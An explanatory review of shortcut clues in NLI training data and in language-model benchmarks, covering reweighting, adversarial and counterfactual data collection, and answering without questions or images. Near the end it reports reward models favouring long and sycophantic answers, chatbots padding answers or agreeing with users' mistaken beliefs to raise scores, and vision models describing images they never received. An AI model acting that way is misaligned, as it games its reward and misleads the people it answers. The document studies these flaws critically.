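The method is a form of reweighting, despite the title. It gives each pair a weight of about 1/*c*^1.5, where *c* is the hypothesis-only model's highest probability for any label, correct or not. Pairs for which that model confidently predicts the wrong label therefore get low weights too, although they are the best evidence against the clues it uses. A true product of experts would make the model being trained learn more from these pairs.

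The fall in agreement is also hard to interpret. A perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as that model is right. Mathew gives two figures for the hypothesis-only model's accuracy, 45.8% and 57.7%. The new training removed all the excess agreement if the lower figure is correct, but there was no excess to begin with if the higher one is.

On 150 SNLI test pairs with negation and high word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, or about six more correct answers. Mathew also reports gains of 1.6 to 3.3 points on tests built to measure negation, paraphrase and similar skills, but did not test the model on another NLI dataset. The study therefore provides little evidence about transfer to other kinds of text.

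### Language that the corpus never contained

All these methods change what a model learns from the pairs it already has. Reweighting gives each pair *x* a weight *w*(*x*) and replaces the training distribution *p*(*x*) with one proportional to *w*(*x*) · *p*(*x*), which is still zero wherever *p*(*x*) is zero. SNLI probably has only a few thousand training pairs with modal verbs such as "should" or "might", and a larger weight on them would only increase the influence of the same few captions, without adding examples such as an obligation in a government report or a belief in a novel.

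He and colleagues showed the same limit by planting a clue in SNLI. They added a word to the hypotheses that revealed the correct label in some training pairs but was random in the test set. When the word was correct in 90% of the training pairs, ordinary models lost about 20 points, while models trained with a product of experts lost at most about 5. When it was correct in every training pair, all the models did no better than guessing. The main model receives a gradient of zero when the clue model is always right, and they conclude that only additional or altered data could then help.

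Pretraining can supply some of the language that SNLI lacks, and discounting clues may encourage a model to use it. But SNLI's clues were not the main obstacle for InferSent on MultiNLI. Adversarially removing them raised its accuracy on the mismatched genres from 47.6% to 49.2%, whereas Liu and colleagues' InferSent scored 70.4% after training on MultiNLI itself. The experiments differ in their details, but the removal method closed less than 2 points of the roughly 23-point gap.

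## Collecting broader, harder or machine-written data

Other researchers changed the training data instead of the training method. MultiNLI had already added more kinds of text. Later projects changed how people write pairs, selected the most useful pairs, or had a language model write new ones. Some projects added more topics and kinds of text, while others made the data harder for current models. Several did both, so it is difficult to tell which change helped.

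### Writing pairs that fool a model

ANLI's workers tried to write examples that a trained model would mislabel. Each worker received a short passage and a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit them, much as SNLI's workers had done, then saw how the model labelled the pair. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If it was wrong, two other people checked the worker's label, and a third settled any disagreement. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model using the new pairs and repeated the process.

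The first round used BERT and passages from Wikipedia. The second and third used groups of RoBERTa models, and the third added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to articles. Confirmed model mistakes made up 18% of the pairs in the first round but only 8% and 9% in the next two. The test sets contain only confirmed mistakes, while the 162,865 training pairs also include pairs the model got right.

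*Adversarial NLI* reports that RoBERTa trained only on ANLI scored 86.3% on MultiNLI's matched genres. The RoBERTa-large that Stacey and colleagues tested scored 85.8% on the same genres after training on SNLI, which has more than three times as many pairs. However, ANLI's passages are much more varied than SNLI's captions, so this comparison does not show that writing pairs to fool a model made them more useful.

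In another experiment, the ANLI researchers replaced part of a combined SNLI and MultiNLI training set with an equal number of ANLI pairs. RoBERTa's accuracy on the three rounds of ANLI rose by 9 to 25 points, but its accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI changed by at most 0.1 points. Pairs written to fool a model therefore helped mainly with other such pairs, at least when the model already had plenty of training data for the other two tests.

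In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) criticise the method, citing earlier findings that it did not improve results on ordinary test sets and that the pairs depend heavily on which model the workers were trying to fool. ANLI's own results support the second point. The RoBERTa models that workers had to fool in the third round scored 20.4% on that round's test set, while BERT, usually the weaker model, scored 33.4% after training on the first two rounds. Liu and colleagues also object that about 58% of ANLI's pairs require outside knowledge, which they consider arguably separate from understanding what a sentence entails. The RTE organisers, by contrast, let annotators assume common knowledge.

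Some of Liu and colleagues' results are more favourable to ANLI. When they replaced part of MultiNLI's training data with ANLI, RoBERTa-large improved on tests that were not written to fool a model. Its score rose from 52.7% to 68.7% on QNLI, which tests whether a sentence answers a question, and from 64.7% to 72.3% on four entailment tests from the BIG-Bench collection.

### Editing a pair to change its label

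Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers edit SNLI pairs as little as possible to make a different label correct. For example, the premise "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" entails the hypothesis that there is an elderly woman in a crowd. One worker changed "woman" to "person" in the premise, which made the pair neutral. Both pairs have the same hypothesis, so a model can't tell their labels apart from the hypothesis alone.

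For each original pair, workers edited the premise to fit each of the other two labels, then did the same with the hypothesis. This produced about 8,300 training pairs from some 1,700 originals. A hypothesis-only model trained on them scored 44.0% on original SNLI pairs, compared with 60.2% for one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The edits removed much of what a model could learn from the hypotheses alone. But Kaushik and colleagues tested transfer to other kinds of text only for classifying reviews and tweets as positive or negative.

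In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested transfer to MultiNLI. RoBERTa did no better after training on the edited collection than after training on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. Adding the edited pairs to the 1,700 originals helped, but adding ordinary pairs would help too. The edited collection also had less varied wording, with 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary pairs.

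Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why training on edited examples can make a model generalise worse. Suppose a caption describes a woman's two children eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something". A worker changes "eating" to "drinking", which turns an entailment into a contradiction. "Two" now appears once with each label, so it doesn't help a model trained on these two pairs predict the label. The model may then ignore the number and mislabel a hypothesis about three children. Joshi and He prove, for a simplified linear model, that editing only a small part of the relevant evidence can lead to larger errors than adding no edited examples.

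They tested this by sorting the edits into types and training RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 1,400 pairs each time. The table shows accuracy on three types of edited pair.

| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on new insertions by 4 points but lowered accuracy on negation changes by 14 points. When Joshi and He included more types of edit in a training set of the same size, transfer to MultiNLI improved.

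Their explanation also fits the uneven results of earlier studies. Edited pairs helped on MultiNLI when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples, but with more data, ordinary pairs covered a wider range of evidence and did better. BERT scored about the same on MultiNLI whether trained on the full edited collection (60.2%) or on ordinary pairs (59.7%), while RoBERTa scored lower with the edited collection (70.0%) than with ordinary pairs (73.8%). Workers also often used negation to create contradictions, which strengthened the existing link between negation and that label. On MultiNLI pairs where a negation does not signal contradiction, training on edited pairs lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7%.

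Two other projects in 2020, one led by Samuel Bowman and the other by Clara Vania, tried different ways of collecting pairs to avoid annotation artifacts. Liu and colleagues describe both results as negative and conclude that the problem is hard. Joshi and He report that Bowman's project also found that editing an example costs about as much as writing a new one. Edited pairs therefore have no price advantage to offset their narrower range.

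### Keeping the difficult pairs

Researchers can also make a dataset harder without collecting new data. AFLite, the filtering method that Le Bras and colleagues studied, removes pairs whose labels are easy to predict. It first uses a RoBERTa model trained on a tenth of the data to turn each remaining pair into a vector. It then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and records how often they label each held-out pair correctly. It deletes the most predictable pairs and repeats the process. Tan and colleagues had deleted pairs that were easy to label from the hypothesis alone. AFLite's vectors represent both sentences, so they can also capture shortcuts such as word overlap.

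Filtering reduced SNLI from 550,000 pairs to 182,000. When RoBERTa-large was trained on the filtered pairs instead of the full corpus, its accuracy on HANS exceptions rose from 88% to 94% for the word-overlap rule, from 28% to 46% for the subsequence rule, and from 22% to 39% for the constituent rule. On NLI Diagnostics, a set of 1,104 pairs chosen to test particular skills, accuracy rose by about 1 to 2 points on pairs that need logic, word meanings or world knowledge, but fell by 2.7 points on pairs about who did what to whom. Training on a random third of SNLI gave better accuracy on world knowledge than training on the filtered third, at 56.4% against 53.9%.

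Like deleting pairs with obvious clues, AFLite can also remove good examples, because it cannot tell why a label is predictable.

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, selected pairs according to how a model's answers change during training. After each pass through the data, they recorded the probability *p* that the model gave to the correct label. They then calculated its mean over *E* passes and its standard deviation:

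μ = (1/*E*) · Σ *p*ₑ and σ = √( (1/*E*) · Σ (*p*ₑ − μ)² ).

These invented figures for three passes show the three kinds of pair they distinguished.

| Kind of pair | Probability after each pass | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Hard to learn | 0.05, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Most SNLI pairs are easy to learn. The hard ones often have the wrong label, so choosing the pairs a model gets wrong most often is risky. Ambiguous pairs were the most useful. RoBERTa-large trained on the most ambiguous third of SNLI scored 92.2% on SNLI and 63.5% on NLI Diagnostics, compared with 92.0% and 61.8% after training on the whole corpus. The gain on NLI Diagnostics is only about 19 more correct answers, and Swayamdipta and colleagues report the best of three runs.

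Some easy pairs are still necessary. On WinoGrande, another task, in which a model chooses the right word to complete a sentence, RoBERTa learned nothing when trained only on the most ambiguous examples if they amounted to less than a quarter of the full training set. Replacing a few of them with easy examples fixed this but lowered accuracy on an outside test.

### Pairs that a language model drafts

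Ambiguous pairs are useful but limited in number, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 write more. They started with the most ambiguous quarter of MultiNLI. For each pair, they found four others with the same label that a trained RoBERTa represented similarly, since such pairs often required similar reasoning. They gave GPT-3 all five as examples, and it wrote new pairs. In one example, the premise was that each part had a 5% probability of being free of defects, and the hypothesis was that there was a 95% chance of a defect. GPT-3 produced the pair "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

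The researchers kept the half of the new pairs on which RoBERTa's answers had varied most during its training. Two crowd workers then labelled each pair and could correct its wording or reject it. In pilot studies, workers who rewrote freely had reintroduced familiar clues, so the researchers asked for minimal changes, and workers reworded only 3.5% of the final pairs. The resulting dataset, WANLI, has 107,885 pairs. The table compares RoBERTa-large trained on WANLI with the same model trained on MultiNLI, which is about four times as large.

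| Outside test | Labels | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI Diagnostics | 3 | 68.5% | 72.7% |
| ANLI | 3 | 32.4% | 41.1% |
| FEVER | 3 | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| HANS | 2 | 78.1% | 89.3% |
| QNLI | 2 | 52.7% | 81.4% |
| WNLI | 2 | 56.1% | 67.3% |
| NQ-NLI (answers to search questions) | 2 | 62.3% | 64.2% |
| BIG-Bench entailment tests | 2 | 64.7% | 85.2% |

Training on WANLI gave higher scores than training on MultiNLI on all eight tests. The largest gains were on tests with two labels, and the gain on FEVER was under 2 points. Training on both datasets together gave lower scores than WANLI alone on seven of the eight tests, so adding many easy pairs can make a model worse.

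The study's main weakness is that it cannot show which step helped, because Liu and colleagues did not test the steps separately. Each variation would have required another large round of human labelling. The dataset is also unbalanced, with contradictions making up only 15% of its pairs, because GPT-3 had difficulty imitating them. Machine-written pairs contain their own clues to the label, but a hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on a balanced version of WANLI, compared with 49.6% on an equally large sample of MultiNLI.

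In *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models*, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) had a language model write premises and hypotheses in many kinds of text, such as essays and Reddit titles. They tested models trained on these pairs on TRUE, a collection of 11 tasks about whether a text is consistent with its source. The small version of T5 did about 7% better when trained on their data than on the best of MultiNLI, ANLI and WANLI. The language model also supplied the labels, although Stacey and colleagues note that labelling NLI pairs is still difficult for language models. Hosseini and colleagues dealt with this by fine-tuning the model first.

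### Choosing 10,000 pairs

Stacey and colleagues looked for a cheaper approach, because companies that fine-tune commercial models pay according to the amount of training data and cannot change the training procedure. They started from the 10,000 SNLI pairs they had used to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini and replaced at most 1,500 of them, keeping the same balance of labels.

One method selected the SNLI pairs about which the fine-tuned model was least certain, measured by entropy:

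*H* = −Σ *p*(*y*) · log *p*(*y*), summed over the three labels.

A pair with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.11, while one with 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 has an entropy of 0.95. Another method joined three hypotheses about the same caption into one. The combined hypothesis is a contradiction if any of the three is, otherwise neutral if any is neutral, and an entailment if all three are.

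They also had GPT-4o-mini write new pairs about topics other than photos. The simple version had one-sentence premises, while the complex version had four-sentence premises and hypotheses that depended on more than one part of the premise. To reduce labelling errors, they kept a pair only if the model gave it the same label eight times.

The table shows average accuracy on the hard and easier outside tests described earlier. For most kinds of pairs, one of the researchers also checked 50 examples for wrong labels.

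| Replacement pairs | Hard tests | Easier tests | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SNLI only) | 59.6% | 79.6% | 4% |
| SNLI, model least certain | 61.1% | 80.3% | 24% |
| SNLI, three hypotheses joined | 60.8% | 78.9% | not reported |
| SNLI, rated difficult by the model | 60.5% | 79.9% | 16% |
| SNLI, model answered wrongly | 59.4% | 78.6% | 54% |
| Synthetic, simple | 58.8% | 83.3% | 4% |
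| Synthetic, complex | 60.9% | 82.2% | 12% |

Harder human-written pairs helped on the hard tests unless too many were mislabelled. Simple synthetic pairs helped only on the easier tests, while complex ones helped on both kinds of test. Label quality mattered for the complex pairs too. Without the requirement for eight matching answers, the average on the hard tests was 58.6%, lower than with SNLI alone.

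The average gain from uncertain pairs shrank from 1.5 to 0.9 points when measured over 20 training runs, though it was statistically significant. About four fifths of it came from COPA-NLI, which tests likely causes and effects, and scores on the other five hard tests changed by less than a point each.

Half of the improvement from simple synthetic pairs came from the school science questions in SciTail. Training on captions had lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on these questions by 12 points, and the synthetic pairs restored 9 of them. The pairs may therefore have helped more by preventing some of this loss than by teaching the model anything new. No method produced a similar recovery on the hard tests, where GPT-4o-mini had averaged 64.8% when prompted.

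Results for other models differed. Complex synthetic pairs raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average on the hard tests from 65.9% to 68.7%, and on the easier ones from 81.4% to 83.5%. For Cohere's Command R, they raised the average on the easier tests by 1.3 points but lowered it on the hard tests by 1.2. The difference might be because Command R was trained on pairs that GPT-4o-mini had written, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemini were each trained on pairs they had written themselves.

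### Breadth or difficulty

Swayamdipta and colleagues selected pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI in the same way, so their results for the two datasets can be compared directly. The table shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy on NLI Diagnostics after training on a third of each dataset.

| Source of the training pairs | Random third | Most ambiguous third |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 60.4% | 63.5% |
| MultiNLI | 64.6% | 66.9% |

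Choosing ambiguous pairs instead of random ones added 3.1 points for SNLI and 2.3 for MultiNLI. Using MultiNLI instead of SNLI added 4.2 points with random pairs and 3.4 with ambiguous ones, even though a third of MultiNLI is fewer pairs than a third of SNLI. Broader data therefore helped slightly more than harder data in this comparison, and using both worked best. But one point on this test is only 11 pairs, and MultiNLI differs from SNLI in its clues as well as its text.

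Stacey and colleagues also repeated part of their experiment with MultiNLI as the starting data. Simple synthetic pairs no longer helped on the easier tests, where the average stayed at about 85.6%. The same pairs had added 3.7 points when the starting data was SNLI, so their benefit seems to come from breadth that captions lack and MultiNLI already has. Harder pairs still helped on the hard tests, where uncertain MultiNLI pairs added 1.4 points and complex synthetic pairs added 1.6.

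WANLI is further evidence that harder examples improve models, since it was built from MultiNLI pairs and models trained on it still performed better than those trained on MultiNLI. But GPT-3 may have added new topics when it generated WANLI's examples, so breadth could explain part of the gain.

Broader training data does not have to come from the same kinds of text as the test data. Stacey and colleagues generated one set of pairs in the five genres that MultiNLI uses for training, and GPT-4o-mini trained with it scored 87.8% on the matched test. The model scored 87.9% when trained with simple synthetic pairs from other kinds of text.

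## The same faults in data for training and testing language models

Four years before SNLI's release, Torralba and Efros (2011) showed in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that image datasets also have recognisable biases. They took 1,000 pictures from each of 12 object recognition datasets and trained a simple classifier to identify which dataset a new picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. This is partly unsurprising, since some datasets contain more street scenes and others more single objects. But when they cropped the pictures to show only cars, a classifier still picked the right dataset out of five 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One dataset had mostly side views of cars, and another had many racing cars.

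They then trained car classifiers on six collections and tested each on all six. The score was average precision, which is highest when a classifier ranks every picture with a car above every picture without one. The average score was 53.4 when the training and test pictures came from the same collection and 27.5 when they came from different ones. Harder test pictures cannot explain the drop, because each collection counts equally as a test set in both averages.

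Torralba and Efros thought researchers paid too little attention to how the choice of negative examples can bias a dataset. A classifier learns to separate cars from whatever its training set includes as "not a car", and may misclassify other pictures without cars. Multiple-choice tests for language models have a similar weakness, because the wrong options determine what a model has to rule out.

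### Answering without the question

The multiple-choice version of a hypothesis-only test hides the question and shows only the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) ran this test in *Artifacts or Abduction* on four open models, using ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text). Every question had four options, and the prompts contained 5 to 25 worked examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model beat the baseline of always giving the most frequent answer, which scores about 25%. LLaMA-2 70B had the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag.

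HellaSwag's correct endings come from human-written text, while an early language model wrote the wrong ones. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 public validation questions. It found language errors in 24% of the correct endings and in 69% of the sets of wrong endings. One wrong ending recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". Without the opening text, ten models still scored between about 32% and 65%, compared with 25% for guessing.

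On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same without the text. Chizhov and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that the text plays no decisive role in about that share of cases. Removing the text lowered Qwen 2.5 32B's score by about 22 points, from about 84% to 62%. Two unrelated test-takers with those scores would both be right on 52% of the questions, so high agreement is partly a result of high accuracy.

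TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner analysed 256 of its multiple-choice questions and found two tricks for finding the right answer without reading the question. One is to discard any option that implies another. If "Jesus turned water into wine" were correct, "water can be turned into wine" would be correct too, but only one option can be correct. The other is to pick the odd one out, because the wrong options often paraphrase the same misconception.

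| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.4% |
| Always picking the odd one out | 73% |
| Both tricks, in theory | 79.6% |
| Both tricks, applied by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.6% |
| GPT-4 at its release, with the question | 60% |

Turner credits Alex Cloud with pointing out a logical flaw in the first trick, which may make the theoretical figure slightly too high.

TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that has only two options per question. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, they argue that models had probably not exploited the flaw much, because nearly all of them scored higher on the new version. They reason that the old version should have been easier if the extra options had helped. But guessing gets 50% on the new version and about 22% on the old one, so scores could rise even if models had exploited the flaw. The close match between models' scores on the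 two versions is better evidence for their claim, though it doesn't rule out that models exploited the flaw.

The new version still has clues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They used each test's training set if it had one. Otherwise, they trained the model on half of the test and scored it on the other half.

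| Test | Guessing | Options only, after training |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag (a cleaned part of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (MMLU with extra wrong options) | 10% | 41% |

Negation is a clue to the label in TruthfulQA, as it is in SNLI. *Judging by the cover* reports that 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of its false ones. If true and false answers are equally common, an answer that opens with a negation is true about 81% of the time. Negation suggests that an answer is true here because the correct reply to a misconception is often "no", whereas in SNLI it suggests that a hypothesis is false.

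GoldenSwag excludes questions that models could answer without the text when prompted, but the clues that remained were still enough for a trained model. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, which makes guessing harder, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the wrong options and probably left its own clues in them.

### Answering without the image

Vision-language models take images as well as text, and researchers test them by asking questions about images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave leading models such questions without the images and without saying they were missing. The models often described an image anyway. The table shows two tests with five options per question, so random guessing would score about 20%.

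| Test | Model | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% |

Asadi and colleagues report that four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six tests when the images were removed. This figure overstates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. On the medical test, GPT-5.1 kept 67% of its accuracy but only 52% of its margin over guessing. The images raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by more than 35 points on both tests in the table.

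Older benchmarks have the same weakness. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models only the text of questions from 18 image benchmarks. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, which has school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which has college-level questions. Random guessing scores about 25% on both.

A model can answer questions about an image without seeing it because it knows the subject or because the questions contain clues. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separate these explanations in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They divide a test into five parts, train Qwen2-7B on the text and answers of four, and score it on the fifth, repeating this until they have scored every part. The model's score before this training reflects what it already knew, and the gain from training reflects patterns in the test.

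| Test | Guessing | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos) | 34.0% | 24.7% | 42.7% |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth and position) | 41.8% | 47.3% | 60.3% |
| VideoMME (general video questions) | 25% | 29.2% | 33.4% |
| MMMU | about 25% | 34.2% | 33.6% |

(The guessing score for VSI-Bench comes from choosing the most common answer to each type of question.)

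VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use questions generated from templates, and their answers are unevenly distributed. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them. MMMU shows almost no learnable pattern, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image, probably by using knowledge from training or inferring the answers from the text.

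The way designers make negative examples can also leave clues to the correct label. Some benchmarks test whether a model recognises that a question has no answer, and designers often create such questions by deleting the correct option or using a fixed wording. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the text separated answerable from unanswerable questions perfectly on one of these tests, but did no better than chance on a new test designed to avoid such clues.

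The answers to questions about images can be much harder to guess. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered 40% to 69% of one set of questions correctly with the image, but 5% to 9% without it.

### Clues and narrowness in training data

Brown and colleagues also measured how training on data made in the same way as a test affects a model's score. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions generated from VSI-Bench's templates but about different scenes. Its accuracy on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the videos, from 36.7% to 57.1%, and by 18.8 points without them, from 25.9% to 44.7%. The text alone was therefore enough for nearly as large an improvement. Someone who saw only the score with videos could easily have thought the model had become much better at judging space and distance.

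Asadi and colleagues similarly trained a language model with 3 billion weights on the questions and answers in ReXVQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. ReXVQA has 572,952 training questions, slightly more than the number of training examples in SNLI. On new questions, the model beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that questions answerable from text alone are also widespread in the training data for video models.

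Chatbots learn from another kind of human judgment as well. Raters compare two answers to the same request, and developers train a reward model to predict which one people prefer. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer *A* to answer *B* is

*P*(*A* preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)))).

Developers train chatbots to write answers that a reward model scores highly. These models often give higher scores to longer answers and to sycophantic ones, which agree with the user.

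Suppose raters choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time, and a reward model can detect only length. The model fits their choices best by scoring the longer answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The raters' preference may be partly reasonable, since a longer answer can contain more useful information. But a chatbot trained on these scores can raise its score by writing more even when it has nothing to add. It can similarly raise its score by agreeing with a user's mistaken belief if raters share that belief or don't check the facts.

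A clue in preference data may do more harm than one in SNLI, because a chatbot trained on that data writes its own answers and can put the rewarded feature into all of them. A classifier trained on SNLI can use a clue such as the word "sleeping" only when someone else has written it.

In HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise invented answers, the long answers are usually the false ones. Turner and Mark Kurzeja found that labelling every answer of more than 27 characters as invented gives 93.3% accuracy on its question-answering part, where GPT-3.5 scored 62.6%. They chose the cut-off to fit the data, which favours the rule slightly. A model trained on HaluEval could learn to label long answers as invented, whereas many reward models learn to score long answers higher.

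Instruction data, the sample requests and answers that teach a pretrained model to follow directions, can also be too narrow. In a small example of this, Stacey and colleagues' language models did worse on most outside tests after fine-tuning on SNLI's captions. Developers often use language models to write instruction data, which can make it repetitive. The hypotheses that GPT-4 wrote for SNLI captions were repetitive too.

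### Whether success without the question is a flaw

Some researchers dispute that a high score from the options alone shows a bad test. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, with and without the questions. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC from the options alone, about 30 points above guessing. The researchers then read 180 samples of written reasoning by three other models. In some samples, the model used superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, it recalled facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. When a model that tried to guess the question chose the correct answer, its guess matched the original 83% of the time on ARC, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly.

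*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a question as flawed only if models can answer it from the options alone without inferring the original question. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the share of questions counted as flawed from 83% to 6%.

Reconstructing a hidden question takes skill, which is a good reason not to call every such success cheating. However, the written reasoning may not show how the model really chose its answer. And even if the reconstruction is impressive, the model got from the options what the question was supposed to supply. The score is then weaker evidence that the model can read and answer a question, which is what most people take it to measure.

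### Removing options or removing questions

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions. A model writes its own answer, and another language model checks whether it matches a reference answer. They tested this on difficult mathematics problems, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 means two sets of grades are identical. Grades from a small checking model reached 0.97 agreement with reliable automatic grading, whereas multiple-choice results reached 0.26. The method needs questions specific enough to have one recognisable answer. It removes clues in the options, but a model could still answer a question about an image without using the image, by relying on the question's wording or general knowledge.

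Other researchers kept the format and deleted the weak questions. Yuan and colleagues removed questions that models could answer without the image, questions that nearly all models got right, and faulty questions, which left 7,262 of 23,250. Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each of three tests.

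That rule also deletes many good questions. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), even if the test contained no clues. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, worse than guessing. Like SNLI's hard pairs, these questions were selected partly because models get them wrong.

Deleting questions can also narrow a test. Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules to remove 54% of VSI-Bench. The benefit of seeing the videos then rose from 12.4 to 16.7 points for the model they had fine-tuned on similar questions, while deleting the same number of questions at random left it unchanged. But the rules removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones, so the shorter test covers a different mixture of skills.

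Researchers disagree about how much the flaws matter for comparing models. Yuan and colleagues' shorter test ranked 27 models almost exactly as the full collection did, and removing the questions that *BenchMarker* flagged for shortcuts did not change the order of ten models. But rankings changed on two of Asadi and colleagues' three tests, and Chandak and colleagues found that they also changed when models wrote their own answers. Yuan and colleagues compared everything from very small open models to leading commercial ones, and differences in ability that large can still show up despite many bad questions. Bad questions are more likely to mislead a developer choosing between two similar models. Even when the ranking stays the same, the scores may be inaccurate, which matters when someone compares a model with doctors.

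Making a test harder does not necessarily make it measure the right thing. Models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro, but some of the added difficulty comes from faulty questions. *BenchMarker* estimates that the share of questions with a correct option marked wrong rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. In one such question, the answer to how much an element's atomic number changes is "zero", and "does not change" is marked wrong.

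Removing clues also cannot add content that a test lacks. HellaSwag's texts are all either video descriptions or how-to articles from WikiHow. Chizhov and colleagues warn that deleting its faulty questions would remove most of the video descriptions and leave mainly how-to articles. The remaining test could be free of clues and still be a poor measure of general commonsense reasoning, which HellaSwag is supposed to assess.

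### Where the comparison with SNLI breaks down

ESIM learned SNLI's clues because it trained on half a million SNLI pairs, but many language models answer benchmark questions without any training on that benchmark. Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone after training on other questions from the test, but 23% when they only prompted it. The higher score shows how much information about the answers the options contain, not how much of it a model without that training uses. The lower score does not prove that the model relies on the options when it can also see the question. The comparison with SNLI is closer when developers train a model on questions made by the same procedure as the test, as in the VSI-Bench experiment.

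A large language model has learned from a much wider range of text than an ESIM trained on captions, so it may have abilities that a narrow test doesn't measure. It may also have weaknesses outside the test's range, which would not show up in its score.

General knowledge also makes it harder to interpret the scores models get when the question or image is withheld. An SNLI hypothesis is about one photo, so general knowledge rarely settles whether it is true. But a well-informed person may be able to answer an exam question about a diagram without seeing the diagram. GPT-4o's score of 52.3% on MMMU without images is therefore a problem for MMMU as a test of vision, but it is not evidence that GPT-4o learned the benchmark's clues.

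Preference ratings are the closest parallel to SNLI in today's training data. In both, people produce labels under a developer's instructions and a model trains directly on them, so a habit that many preference raters share can affect what a reward model rewards.
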